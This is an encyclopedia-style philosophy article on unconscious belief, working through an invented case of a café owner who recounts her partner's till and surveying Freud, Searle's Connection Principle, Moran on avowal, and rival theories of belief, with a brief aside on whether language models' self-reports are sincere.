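# Unconscious belief: when behaviour shows that an agent believes something it is not aware of believing

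## Belief, awareness and the question of unconscious belief

An unconscious belief is a belief that a person holds without being aware of holding it. Philosophers and psychologists usually use the idea to explain why someone says one thing, apparently in good faith, but behaves as though the opposite were true. They disagree about whether that explanation is ever correct and what evidence could support it.

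In an invented case, Dana owns a café with a business partner. When people ask whether she trusts him, she sincerely says that she does. If they ask whether he might be taking money from the till, she thinks about it and says no. Yet she recounts the till every night he closes, and on no other night. Does Dana believe he may be stealing?

In everyday thinking, people say what they believe, and their beliefs guide their actions. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* accepts both ideas as rules of thumb but points out that they cannot both hold without exception, because some people assert one thing, endorse it on reflection, and still behave as though they believed the opposite. Its example is an elite sportsplayer who gives a wrong account of how one should play. Dana likewise trusts her partner if the test is what she sincerely says, but suspects him if the test is how she acts. Part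 of the disagreement is about which test is worth having. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* favours conduct, on the ground that people ought to care most about how someone acts and reacts overall.

### Beliefs and judgements

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the state of taking something to be true, whether or not one is thinking of it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) note in *Belief* that speakers of English and many other languages often say "I believe that..." to signal either a faith-like conviction or that they are not sure. The philosophical term implies neither, so it also covers mundane beliefs, such as people's beliefs that they have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. A belief's intentional content is what the belief is about and how it represents it. In Dana's case, the disputed content is that her partner *may* be stealing, not that he is.

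At any given time, people are thinking about very few of their beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about snails for several days, and then mentions the fact during a video about molluscs. Kai believed it all along. A belief that persists while the person thinks of other things or sleeps is called a standing belief.

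A judgement, by contrast, is the conscious event of accepting something as true. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, illustrate the difference with arithmetic. Most adults have believed that 2 + 2 = 4 since elementary school, but they rarely bring it to mind. In this usage, judging includes recalling an opinion one already has as well as forming a new one. When Dana says that she trusts her partner, she expresses a judgement, but she may also have a standing belief that conflicts with it. The definitions allow for this because a belief is a state and a judgement is an event, and a person could have one without the other.

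Philosophers have long differed over which of the two is more basic. Crane and Farkas contrast David Hume with the nineteenth-century philosopher Alexander Bain. Hume held that belief consists in a conscious feeling that gives an idea more force than mere imagination does, while Bain held that it consists in readiness to act. For Bain, someone who believes that a gold sovereign is worth twenty shillings shows it by accepting the coin in exchange for the shillings. Bain seems to have had conscious episodes in mind too, but his account, unlike Hume's, carries over easily to standing beliefs. If a standing belief is only the trace left by a conscious conviction, it is hard to see how Dana could have a suspicion that she never consciously had, but this poses no special difficulty if a belief is a basis for action.

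### Four meanings of "unconscious"

Crane (2017), in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, argues that all beliefs are unconscious. He says that beliefs are dispositions, and that a disposition that lasts through sleep cannot itself be conscious; only thinking can be conscious. In this sense, calling Dana's suspicion unconscious would not distinguish it from her belief that she owns a café. "Unconscious" has at least four meanings, and most of them are less sweeping than they sound.

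Sometimes calling a belief unconscious means only that it is not in mind at the moment. Kai's belief about snails was unconscious in this sense for days, and many beliefs that people act on quickly plausibly are too. *Suppressed Belief* describes a footballer who intercepts the ball and passes it between two opponents. Observers explain the pass by saying that the player believed the gap was wide enough, though the player had no time to reflect on it. Presumably the player could have said so if someone had stopped the game and asked. This kind of unconsciousness is ordinary, and nobody in the debate disputes it.

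"Unconscious" can also mean that the holder cannot report the belief when asked. The philosopher D. H. Finkelstein held, roughly, that a belief is conscious if its holder can express it simply by ascribing it to herself, and unconscious if she cannot. Dana seems unable to do this. She can say the words "I think he may be stealing", but she would not be sincerely expressing a suspicion.

A further meaning concerns how the holder could find out about the belief. Suppose that Dana's accountant shows her a calendar with every recount marked on it, and she says, "I suppose I must think he's stealing." She has now reported the belief, if she has it, but in the way she might report someone else's. Her statement is not an avowal, meaning a sincere statement of one's own belief that does not rest on evidence about oneself. *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief* (2004)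 defines a belief as conscious if its holder has ascribed it to herself without relying on evidence about her behaviour, and as unconscious otherwise. Taken literally, this definition seems to count too many beliefs as unconscious, since most people have never ascribed to themselves their beliefs about their own furniture. Requiring only the *ability* to self-ascribe a belief without such evidence looks closer to what the definition needs.

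*Suppressed Belief* considers one explanation of how a person could come to depend on evidence in this way. For example, a man cannot avow his belief that his brother is their parents' favourite child, because the belief belongs to a second centre of consciousness within him. He can learn about that centre only as he learns about other people, from behaviour and emotions. The article objects that this explanation does not cover every kind of unconscious belief, and offers the footballer as a counterexample. Dana's case does not obviously need a second centre of consciousness either, since she may simply have a state that she has no direct way of knowing about.

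Finally, "unconscious" can mean without any felt quality. Most philosophers would accept that a standing belief feels like nothing while its holder is asleep, so in this sense Dana's suspicion would be no different from her knowledge of arithmetic. Smithies, however, holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to feel convinced. On his view, if Dana is not disposed to feel convinced that her partner may be stealing, she does not believe it, however often she counts the money. A defender of the unconscious belief would have to reply that she is so disposed but that something keeps the feeling from arising.

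An unconscious belief, in the disputed sense, is therefore a standing belief that its holder would not sincerely report when asked and cannot discover just by considering the question. The holder could still learn of it from evidence about themselves, as Dana could from the accountant's calendar.

### What four theories of belief would look for

Whether Dana has such a belief depends partly on what it takes to have any belief. There are four main accounts of this, and different facts about her matter on each.

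Representationalism holds that believing something means having an inner representation of it that plays the right role in thought and action. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in an internal "language of thought". Someone believes what the sentence expresses when it is in their "belief box", a metaphor for playing that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representationalist view.

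A representationalist would look for a stored representation that the partner may be stealing, which Dana uses in planning and inference. Her sincere denial need not count against it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe "fragmented" models of memory, in which a person keeps beliefs in separate stores and can update one belief without changing another, even if the two are logically related. Dana could have "he is honest" in one store and "he may be stealing" in another. But a pattern of behaviour can also arise without a matching representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a chess program whose many specific strategies almost always bring its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents that aim. Dana's recounting might be a similar by-product.

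For a dispositionalist, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of that belief, and inner mechanisms matter only because they support these dispositions. Older versions of the theory concentrated on outward behaviour, but people with the same belief behave differently when their desires differ. Someone who expects rain and likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel therefore includes private thoughts and feelings as well. Besides Dana's counting, a dispositionalist of this kind would ask whether missing money would surprise her, whether she is relieved when the total comes out right, and whether she lets her partner sign cheques. If the answers conflict, she may be what Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, calls an "in-between" case, where it is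 not quite right either to ascribe the belief or to deny it.

According to interpretationism, an agent has the beliefs that, from an observer's point of view, best make sense of its behaviour as rational. An observer who predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to an agent, and assuming that it will act sensibly in light of them, is taking what Daniel Dennett calls "the intentional stance". If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of both actions together in a way that no physical description of her movements does.

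An interpretationist would ask whether a suspicion of theft, together with a wish not to lose money, predicts Dana's evenings more simply and accurately than the alternatives do. A fondness for tidy accounts does worse, since it also predicts recounts on other nights. But her denials are behaviour too, and a good interpretation has to make sense of them. Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, defends the related view that to believe is to live in a pattern that an actual attributor identifies with taking the world to be some way, so whether Dana has the belief depends partly on who is attributing it.

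Functionalism holds that a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what typically causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what it typically leads to. A functionalist would ask whether evidence of theft, such as a short till, produced the state behind Dana's counting, and whether that state combines with her other beliefs, so that news of her partner's debts would make her count more carefully. Functionalists also commonly expect a believer to assert the belief when conditions favour sincerity, and Dana does not. Because the role covers only what a belief typically causes, a state that lacks one of these effects may still be a belief, but this leaves unclear how many effects can be missing before the state is something else.

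Functionalism is compatible with the other three theories, and Fodor held both it and representationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats dispositionalism as a limiting case of functionalism, in which only a belief's effects define it, not its causes. The origin of Dana's checking could therefore directly affect whether a functionalist calls the state behind it a belief, whereas for a dispositionalist it is at most evidence of what else she is disposed to do.

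### Three questions

The puzzle about Dana raises three separate questions: whether unconscious belief is possible, what would show that an agent has one, and which agents the inference applies to.

Some doubts about whether unconscious beliefs can exist come from the idea that a belief must at least be able to become conscious. Crane and Farkas raise a different doubt. They accept that unconscious states guide behaviour, but deny that these states are always beliefs. An employer who keeps hiring men may be fully convinced that women are equally able, and simply feel more comfortable around men. Likewise, Dana might find her partner irritating and be readier to redo his work. In their view, the unconscious mind need not divide neatly into beliefs and desires, and people who attribute a belief are using a simplified model of something messier.

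Crane illustrates this mess with Sam, an art critic invented by Dennett, who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Crane adds that Sam leaves his son out of a secret nomination for a major prize. Perhaps Sam does not think the paintings are great, or perhaps he does and is too scrupulous to favour his own child. Crane thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Sam believes the paintings are great, because his many dispositions towards his son are not all consistent. Dana's case looks clearer than Sam's, but perhaps only because the description of her is so short.

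Even if unconscious beliefs are possible, we still need to ask whether Dana's behaviour is evidence of one. People check things that they believe are fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia borrows an example from Michael Bratman, in which someone believes that a ladder is stable but tests it before climbing because so much depends on it. Dana could likewise believe that her partner is honest and check anyway. This explanation doesn't easily account for the nights when she does *not* recount, because a general policy of caution should cover them too. How strongly those nights suggest that she believes her partner is dishonest depends on how much more probable her pattern of checking would be if she believed this than if she didn't.

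Infants and animals give no reports that could conflict with their behaviour. Davidson concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini reply that most theories of belief are compatible with belief in such creatures, since an animal without language could still have the right dispositions, or an inner representation of food behind a screen. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, do produce fluent reports, but those reports may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Philosophers used to assume that artificial systems such as thermostats and chess computers could count as believers only on a strongly dispositionalist view. Mandelbaum and Ballarini think language models challenge that assumption, because they may qualify under a wider range of theories if their capacities to represent things are complex enough.

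The definition of unconscious belief is hard to apply to cats or language models. Dana's case is puzzling because she does not sincerely report the belief when asked. No cat would report a belief when asked, so a cat's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of one. A language model does give reports, but it is unclear what would make them sincere.

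## Must a belief be able to become conscious?

When Sigmund Freud claimed that people have thoughts and wishes of which they are unaware, the most common reply was that he had contradicted himself. Many of his contemporaries took "mental" to mean "conscious", which makes an unconscious mental state contradictory by definition. Wakefield (2018), in *Freud and Philosophy of Mind*, calls this the semantic objection. If it succeeds, Dana cannot unconsciously suspect her partner, however she behaves, because unconscious suspicion is impossible for anyone.

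In his 1915 essay "The Unconscious" (reissued in German as *Das Unbewusste*, Reclam, 2016), Freud argued that people who equate the mental with the conscious are either assuming what they need to prove or proposing a convention about how to use the word "mental". Nobody can refute a convention, but Freud thought this was a bad one. Under it, Kai's belief about snails would stop being mental when he turned to something else and become mental again when the video came on.

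Freud's opponents could say that a latent memory is only a bodily trace, from which something mental may later arise. Freud replied that no one could say anything about these traces in physical terms, whereas they were easy to describe as ideas, strivings or decisions and could, with some effort, be made conscious. Scientists now know far more about how brains store memories than they did in 1915, so the first half of this reply is now weaker. The second half still has some force. So does the opponents' suggestion, and John Searle based an argument on a version of that suggestion in 1990.

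### Freud's two arguments

Even if the phrase "unconscious mental state" is not contradictory, there might be no such states. Freud gave one argument that we need to assume that they exist, and another that this assumption is legitimate.

Freud thought we need to assume unconscious mental states because there are gaps in what people are conscious of. Healthy people have dreams and make slips, and ill people have symptoms and compulsions, and often nothing in their conscious thinking explains these. Ideas also come to everyone from no known source, and people reach conclusions without knowing how they worked them out. Freud argued that unconscious states filling the gaps would make sense of these episodes together, whereas they remain disconnected and unintelligible if only conscious states are mental. He considered this a good enough reason to go beyond what people directly experience. He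 added that if analysts could use the assumption to influence the course of conscious thought, their success would prove it beyond dispute. That goes too far, since a treatment can work for reasons other than the ones its inventor gives.

Dana has a gap of this kind, since nothing she consciously thinks explains the pattern of her recounts, and a suspicion would fill it.

Freud argued that the inference is legitimate because we already make it about other people. Each of us is directly aware only of our own consciousness. We attribute minds to others because of what they say and do, since this makes their behaviour intelligible. Freud asked his readers to treat themselves the same way. If I have done something that I cannot connect with the rest of my mental life, I should judge it as if someone else had done it, and explain it by the mental life I would attribute to that person. He observed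 that people are often good at interpreting in others the same acts that they refuse to interpret in themselves. If Dana watched another café owner recount the till in the same pattern, she would probably guess why.

Freud noted that when we infer that other people have minds, we infer conscious minds. Applying the same inference to oneself therefore seems to establish a second consciousness in the same person, much like the one that *Suppressed Belief* considers. Freud gave three reasons for rejecting this result. First, a consciousness that its own bearer knows nothing about hardly deserves the name, and anyone who objects to unconscious mental states will not find an unconscious consciousness more acceptable. Second, the hidden processes seem to be independent of one another, so there would have to be a third consciousness, a fourth, and perhaps endlessly many. Third, and most important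 in his view, some of these processes have features that seem alien to us and directly contradict what we know of consciousness. He concluded that the inference establishes mental acts that lack consciousness.

This revision weakens the analogy. With other people, we reason from behaviour to a mind like our own, and Freud himself noted that this inference becomes less reliable as its object becomes less like us. Yet he used it to infer states unlike any we are acquainted with, because they lack the consciousness that his critics considered essential to the mental. The analogy can support the idea that something organised lies behind Dana's counting, but a critic can still ask why it should count as mental.

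Wakefield argues that Freud's argument from gaps in consciousness cannot stand alone, because everyone can agree that something fills the gaps while disagreeing about whether it is a mental state or only a brain process. To choose between these, we need a prior account of what makes a state mental.

Wakefield thinks that Freud had an argument for unconscious mental states, scattered through his writings. The philosopher Franz Brentano, who taught Freud at university, held that conscious states are directed at objects, as beliefs and desires are always about something. Brentano also held that all mental states are conscious. On Wakefield's reconstruction, Freud kept the first idea and dropped the second. He took conscious states as the standard examples of the mental and concluded that their underlying nature was representation. Chemists did something similar with gold. People first identified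 it by its colour and weight, but once chemists had identified the element, they could recognise gold that did not look yellow. Likewise, if representation is what makes a state mental, then a brain state that represents something is mental whether or not it is conscious.

This answers the semantic objection, because Freud no longer needs to change what "mental" means. He only needs to be right about the nature of the things it applies to. But as Wakefield acknowledges, Freud never explained how a brain state without consciousness could represent anything. Searle argues that it could do so only if it were the kind of state that could become conscious.

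### Searle's Connection Principle

Searle, an American philosopher, argued in a 1990 article and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that any unconscious state with intentional content must be accessible to consciousness in principle. He called this conclusion the Connection Principle.

Searle accepted that some beliefs are unconscious. According to *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality* (González-Castán, 1999), he distinguished the "shallow" unconscious, which could in principle become conscious, from the "deep" unconscious, which could not. A sleeper's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is shallow. Some linguists attribute to speakers rules of grammar that they can never become aware of by introspection. These rules would be deep, and Searle held that no such mental states exist. Dana's suspicion would be shallow if some event, such as catching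 her partner stealing, could bring it to mind.

Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, and Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstruct the reasoning. A simplified version follows.

1. Some unconscious states really do have intentional content.
2. Every state with intentional content presents its object under some aspect. Searle calls this its aspectual shape.
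3. Facts that an outside observer could establish, whether about behaviour or about neurons, do not constitute an aspect.
4. While a state is unconscious, it consists of nothing but neurophysiology.
5. So an unconscious state must get its aspect from its relation to something else.
6. The only thing that could provide it is a conscious thought that the state could become or produce.
7. So every unconscious state with intentional content could be conscious.

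The evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus, but someone can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing that the morning star is. The two beliefs concern the same object under different aspects. Likewise, if Dana's partner always closes on Tuesdays, suspecting *her partner* and suspecting *whoever closes on Tuesdays* are different suspicions about the same man. Searle asks what makes an unconscious suspicion one of these and not the other. He finds nothing in the neurons that could settle it. He thinks it depends on what Dana would be thinking if the suspicion were conscious.

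### Are aspects beyond the reach of outside facts?

Few philosophers would dispute that beliefs present things under aspects. Searle also argues that unconscious states have real content, because we use them to explain what people do, and our talk about them would explain nothing if it were only metaphorical. The claim that no fact about behaviour or neurons can constitute an aspect is much more controversial.

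Dana's behaviour in more situations would show which of the two suspicions she has. If she went home without recounting on a Tuesday when an employee closed, that would suggest that she suspects her partner and not whoever closes on Tuesdays. Block (1990), in *Consciousness and Accessibility*, notes that defenders of cognitive science can also reply by appealing to the language of thought. If believing something involves having an inner sentence, "the evening star" and "the morning star" can have different inner expressions, and the difference doesn't depend on whether anyone is conscious of either.

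Searle's answer draws on an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose someone unconsciously believes that there are rabbits in England. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as a leg still joined to the animal. As Kriegel explains, the believer's neurons stand in the same causal and informational relations to the parts as to the rabbits. The belief seems to be about rabbits rather than rabbit parts, but those relations cannot be what makes it so.

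Another reply comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains what a representation is about by its biological function. This is roughly what the mechanisms that produce and use the representation did in the past that led natural selection to preserve them. A fish's alarm state could be about predators because states of that type helped its ancestors survive by escaping predators. On this view, Searle may be right that an unconscious state contains only neurons but wrong that its content must come from a possible conscious thought, since it can come from the past. Philosophers who ground content in what an individual has learned can also say that it comes from the past. But Searle applies the rabbit argument here too. Every ancestor that escaped from a predator also escaped from undetached predator parts, so the state's function seems to be described equally well in terms of either.

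Kriegel objects that Searle thinks a conscious thought about rabbits is definitely about rabbits but does not explain what makes it so. If the explanation is some subtle natural relation between the thinker's brain and rabbits, an unconscious state might stand in the same relation. Otherwise, what fixes the content of the conscious thought lies outside nature. Kriegel suspects that Searle might accept this, but most philosophers of mind would not. The rabbit example is a problem for theories of content in general, and Searle has not shown that consciousness solves it.

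### Ludwig's dilemma

Ludwig's objection does not depend on any theory of content. He accepts the Connection Principle and thinks it important, but denies that Searle's argument establishes it. He disputes the claim that an unconscious person's neurophysiology is not sufficient to give a state its aspect. Without this claim, there is no reason to look for anything further, such as a possible conscious thought.

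"Sufficient" could mean logically or causally sufficient. Facts about the brain are logically sufficient for an aspect if they entail it, so that someone could in principle deduce it from a complete description of the neurons. They are causally sufficient if, given the laws of nature, any brain they describe will have a state with that aspect, whether or not anyone could deduce it.

If Searle means only that the brain is not logically sufficient for a thought's aspect, it may still be causally sufficient, and then Dana's brain is enough to give her suspicion its content without a conscious thought. So he must mean that the brain is not causally sufficient either. If neurophysiology is never causally sufficient for an aspect, then it is not sufficient for conscious thoughts, which contradicts Searle's explicit claim that neurophysiological facts are always causally sufficient for mental ones.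 If it is sufficient for conscious thoughts but not for unconscious ones, he has assumed without argument what his opponents deny.

In his reply to commentators, Searle said that specifying the features of neurons does not yet specify an aspect, even though aspects always exist in neurons. Ludwig accepts this for the sake of argument but points out that it concerns only entailment, so it does not follow that a state lacks its aspect when it is unconscious. This seems right, and it leaves Searle without an argument for treating conscious and unconscious states differently.

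The inference that *only* conscious thoughts could be the source of an aspect is also open to doubt. Ludwig worries that it may reflect only a failure of imagination, and Searle himself described the argument as "explanatory though not demonstrative". Ludwig thinks a better argument for the principle starts by asking what makes an unconscious state belong to one person rather than another.

### What "accessible in principle" means

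We would learn little from even a sound argument for the Connection Principle until we knew what makes a state accessible in principle. Searle did not want the principle to exclude states that brain damage or repression keeps from consciousness. He imagined people with a blockage that stops their desire for water from ever becoming conscious. As Block reads him, their desire is still accessible in principle because they are in the same brain state that produces a conscious desire for water in us.

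Block turned this example against Searle. In some dialects of English, speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". They seem to follow a rule that the "g" is soft in words formed from verbs ending in "ng" and hard otherwise. They can't just have memorised a list of words, because if you tell them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", with a soft "g". No one is conscious of applying the rule. But Block imagines a species of More Conscious People, who are in the same brain state as we are when they apply the rule, and who are conscious of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, we have a blockage too, and the rule is accessible to us in principle. Since we can tell such a story about any deep unconscious state, the Connection Principle no longer rules anything out.

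Kriegel's interpretation of the principle could help Searle here. Kriegel takes a state to be potentially conscious if the laws of psychology allow it to be conscious. This is narrower than the widest sense of possibility, in which even an amoeba might be conscious. Searle could then say that the laws of human psychology allow conscious thirst but not conscious awareness of the "ng" rule, and that what other species can do is irrelevant. But if the thirsty people with the blockage are a separate species with its own psychological laws, he would have to deny that they want water. He would also need a way to tell a law of psychology from a very widespread blockage.

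Block also distinguished two senses of "conscious". In the first, a state is conscious if the person can use it in reasoning and report it. Block argued that the principle is implausible in this sense, because two states could have the same content and differ only in which other parts of the mind can use them. In the second, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Searle then needs to show that there is nothing it is like to be in the states he calls unconscious, and a person's failure to report them does not show this. Searle replied that he did not recognise the first sense. By consciousness he meant the subjective awareness that begins when someone wakes up and continues until they fall into dreamless sleep. On his view, a driver on "automatic pilot" is inattentive but still conscious of the road, because otherwise the car would crash.

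In *What Is the Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore tried to find a version of the principle that was both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. One version they considered requires only that we can coherently imagine an unconscious state being conscious. They said cognitive scientists can agree with that, and could even welcome a "consciousness pill" that let speakers introspect their rules of grammar. Another version requires only that someone could have a conscious thought with the same content, but having such a thought doesn't make the unconscious state conscious. Linguists consciously think about rules of grammar without becoming conscious of the states that guide their own speech. Similarly, when people ask Dana whether her partner might be stealing, she consciously considers the possibility and rejects it, but this doesn't make her suspicion conscious.

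Fodor and Lepore concluded that the principle must mean that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious. They then gave a reason to doubt this. A state's kind is essential to it, since a doubt that it will rain could not have been a belief that it will. Its kind depends at least partly on what it can cause, and becoming conscious changes what it can cause. So some states might be unable to become conscious without turning into different states. They suggested that this could happen when a word is on the tip of someone's tongue. People in this situation guess the word's first letter, number of syllables and stress pattern better than chance, so they are presumably thinking of it unconsciously. Perhaps that unconscious thought could not itself have been a conscious recollection, just as some whispers could not have been shouts.

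The objection is weaker against beliefs than against events like these. Kai's belief about snails seems to stay the same belief whether or not he is thinking about them. But if a belief is a standing state and a judgement is a conscious event, strictly speaking the belief only helps to produce the judgement and never turns into it. So the natural way to save the Connection Principle for beliefs is to require that an unconscious belief could *cause* a conscious judgement with the same content.

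In his 1994 reply to Fodor and Lepore, which González-Castán quotes, Searle said there is nothing mysterious about potential. A substance in a sealed bottle is a poison because its structure enables it to poison someone, even if it never does. Similarly, he said, when we talk about unconscious mental states, we are talking about the causal powers of the brain. González-Castán objects that a seed has the power to produce a tree, but no one would call it an unconscious tree. If an unconscious belief is only a neural structure that can produce a conscious thought, why call it a belief? Searle would then have returned to the view of Freud's opponents, that a latent memory is a bodily trace and not a mental state, and he would be making a claim that no cognitive scientist would deny.

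### If content comes from experience

Several philosophers have thought that content depends on consciousness in some way, and Searle's argument may fail even if they are right. The differences between their accounts of unconscious belief are clearest if we imagine that Dana's suspicion could *never* become conscious, even with the help of an accountant or therapist, or after a sudden loss.

A belief that cannot become conscious poses no special difficulty for anyone who thinks that representation does not depend on consciousness. Freud compared our awareness of our own mental processes to our perception of the outside world, and an object can exist even if nobody can perceive it. Fodor and Millikan could agree that Dana has the belief, provided that she has an inner state with the right role or function.

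On Searle's view, Dana still believes that her partner may be stealing if a brain injury blocks a state that would otherwise produce that conscious thought. But if the state is of a kind that never produces such thoughts in anyone, she has no unconscious belief, only neural activity that makes her recount the till. Smithies holds that belief requires a disposition to feel convinced, so if he counts a permanent block as removing that disposition, he would deny that Dana has the belief even in the injury case.

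Colin McGinn suggested in 1988 that all content originally belongs to conscious states, and that unconscious states have content only derivatively, as words do. The word "cat" is about cats because people use it to mean cats. Similarly, if someone says that she is flying to the capital of Georgia and boards a plane to Atlanta, we interpret her as believing that Atlanta is the capital, because this makes sense of what she does. On Kriegel's reading, her unconscious belief may consist only in her being open to this interpretation. The view resembles interpretationism, except that an interpreter must at some point be conscious. If every interpretation were unconscious, each would need a further interpretation to give it content, without end.

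McGinn gives conscious states this privilege because he thinks they have two faces. When you consciously see a laptop, your experience is directed at the laptop, but it also presents the laptop *to you*. An unconscious perception might carry information about the laptop, as tracks in the snow carry information about a thief's route, without presenting it to anyone. McGinn infers that only conscious states have content in their own right. Kriegel finds this description of experience accurate, but he admits that others may not recognise it in their own case. Even if it is accurate, McGinn still needs the premise that a state has content in its own right only if it presents that content to someone, and Freud would have rejected that premise. Kriegel also raises the objection that being aware of one's own experience may itself involve a state that is about something. If so, McGinn presupposes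 part of what he wants to explain.

On McGinn's view, Dana can have the suspicion, in the derivative sense, even if it could never become conscious *to her*, as long as attributing it to her is the best way to explain and predict what she does. Her accountant's conscious interpretation of her behaviour might be enough for her to have it.

Kriegel also describes a more radical position, on which unconscious states have no real intentional content, derivative or otherwise. When a fish flees from a whale, its brain carries information about what is approaching, and this explains why it flees. But there may be no fact about whether the information concerns a whale or undetached whale parts, and nothing in the fish's behaviour depends on the difference. A defender of this position could say the same about people. Dana has a state that carries information about risk to the till on certain nights,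 and it makes her count. On this view, the state is not a belief that her partner may be stealing, even if she could become conscious of it tomorrow.

This avoids Searle's problem of explaining how mere neurons can have an aspect, and it shows that a state can explain behaviour without having full intentional content. But Fodor and Lepore point out that if unconscious states had no real content of their own, nobody could literally put sugar in their coffee to make it sweet unless the thought "this will sweeten it" passed through their mind at the time. That objection also applies to McGinn, who would give the unspoken belief about sugar only borrowed content. Most of what people do depends on beliefs they don't stop to think about, and a theory that casts doubt on all of these beliefs gives no special reason to doubt Dana's suspicion.

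## What it means to be unaware of a belief, and how to test for it

Suppose that Dana does believe, without being aware of it, that her partner may be stealing. Her case is unusual because people normally know what they believe without being told, even though they may need to be told other facts about themselves, such as their blood type.

### Answering a question about belief by considering the world

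The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people rarely answer questions about their beliefs by examining themselves. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies, alliances and governments, just as you would if they had asked whether there *will* be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because people seem to look through the question about their mind to the question about the world.

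The American philosopher Richard Moran developed the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). For Moran, an avowal is a statement of belief that a speaker makes by considering the facts the belief is about, rather than by looking inward or observing her own behaviour. Someone who looks at a bird's markings and says "I believe that's a goldfinch" has avowed a belief.

It is not obvious why thinking about birds should tell you what you believe about birds, since birds and beliefs are different things. Moran thinks the method works because rational people are committed to treating their reasoning about a question as settling what they believe, not because logic guarantees it. If you had weighed all the evidence for rain and still had no idea whether you believed it was raining, it would be hard to say why you had weighed it.

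However, the question "Do you believe that he is honest?" can mean two things. In *Expression and the transparency of belief*, García Rodríguez distinguishes asking someone *whether to* believe something from asking whether she *already* believes it. When Dana thinks about her partner and says that he is not taking money, she may be answering only the first question. Her answer gives her present judgement, but it doesn't show whether she suspected him before anyone asked, or whether she still does.

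Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias*, describes a case of self-deception in which the method goes wrong for this reason. Someone reasons her way to a conclusion and comes to think she believes it, but she doesn't. She already has an unconscious belief to the contrary, which does not respond to her reasoning. If Dana is like this, thinking harder about her partner's honesty could make her more confident in a false view of what she believes.

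### Knowing about a belief without being able to avow it

Dana could also learn about her suspicion from her accountant's calendar. Would this make the suspicion conscious? Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, from her analyst's interpretations and her own view of the evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she asks herself whether he did betray her, she concludes that he didn't, or she can't decide. She will say "I believe that he betrayed me" but not "He betrayed me."

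Her position resembles a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" could easily be true, since people don't believe every truth, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The patient seems to be in a position to say, "I believe that he betrayed me, but he didn't." The same remark about someone else's belief would be ordinary.

One proposal is that a conscious belief is a belief that its holder believes she has. The patient is a counterexample, since she correctly believes that she has the belief, but it is still not conscious. More or better information would not change this. Moran imagines a person who knows her own attitudes instantly, infallibly and without inference, as if reading her own mind. She could still be unable to avow any of them. According to Moran, she and the patient both lack the ability to *endorse* the belief, that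 is, to speak for its truth.

An unconscious belief can be defined as one that its holder would not sincerely report and cannot discover just by considering the question. The patient complicates this definition because she met both conditions before her analysis but now meets only the second. She would report the belief if asked, but she still can't discover it by thinking about the person concerned. It seems best to say that she knows about the belief but does not hold it consciously. A correct report is therefore not enough to show that a belief is conscious, because it also matters how the person arrived at the report.

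A sceptic could reply that the patient does not have the belief, and that her analyst has talked her into a mistake. Moran answers that the patient's failure to avow the belief is only one piece of evidence, and that we would need a reason to let it outweigh everything else she says, feels and does. That is fair, but someone who thinks, like Smithies, that belief requires a disposition to feel convinced has a reason to give avowals special weight.

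The philosopher Georges Rey instead distinguished the attitudes people avow from the "central" attitudes that explain what they do, and compared the word "belief" to the word "jade", which covers two different minerals. On this view, Dana has an avowed belief that her partner is honest and a central belief that he may not be. Moran objects that if these are simply different kinds of thing, they don't conflict, so we can no longer say what is wrong with Dana. But a judgement and a standing belief are also different kinds of thing, and they can conflict if they are incompatible answers to the same question, as a thermometer reading and a weather forecast can. Moran's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that avowing something is itself behaviour, so any central attitude that explains what Dana does must also fit with what she avows.

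Moran also explains why the difference between avowing and reporting a belief matters to the person who holds it. If you convince someone that there is no good reason for a belief she can avow, she will normally give it up. But the patient could agree that she has no reason to feel betrayed and add that this is irrelevant to whether she does, because her view of the facts no longer controls her attitude. This is presumably why psychoanalysts regard a merely intellectual acceptance of an interpretation as resistance rather than a cure.

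### Finkelstein's criterion and Lee's alternative

Finkelstein's criterion, that people can express a conscious belief simply by ascribing it to themselves, seems to classify the patient correctly. She can ascribe the belief to herself, but she is then only reporting it, as she might report that she has high blood pressure.

This depends on what counts as expressing a belief. Unnsteinsson argues in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* that unconscious states can determine what a speaker expresses. Suppose Dana looks at the calendar and says bitterly, "So I think he's stealing." She may think she is repeating her accountant's inference when her words express her own suspicion. If so, Finkelstein's criterion would seem to count the suspicion as conscious. He could avoid this by requiring the speaker to express the belief by endorsing it, which would bring his criterion close to Moran's idea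 of avowal.

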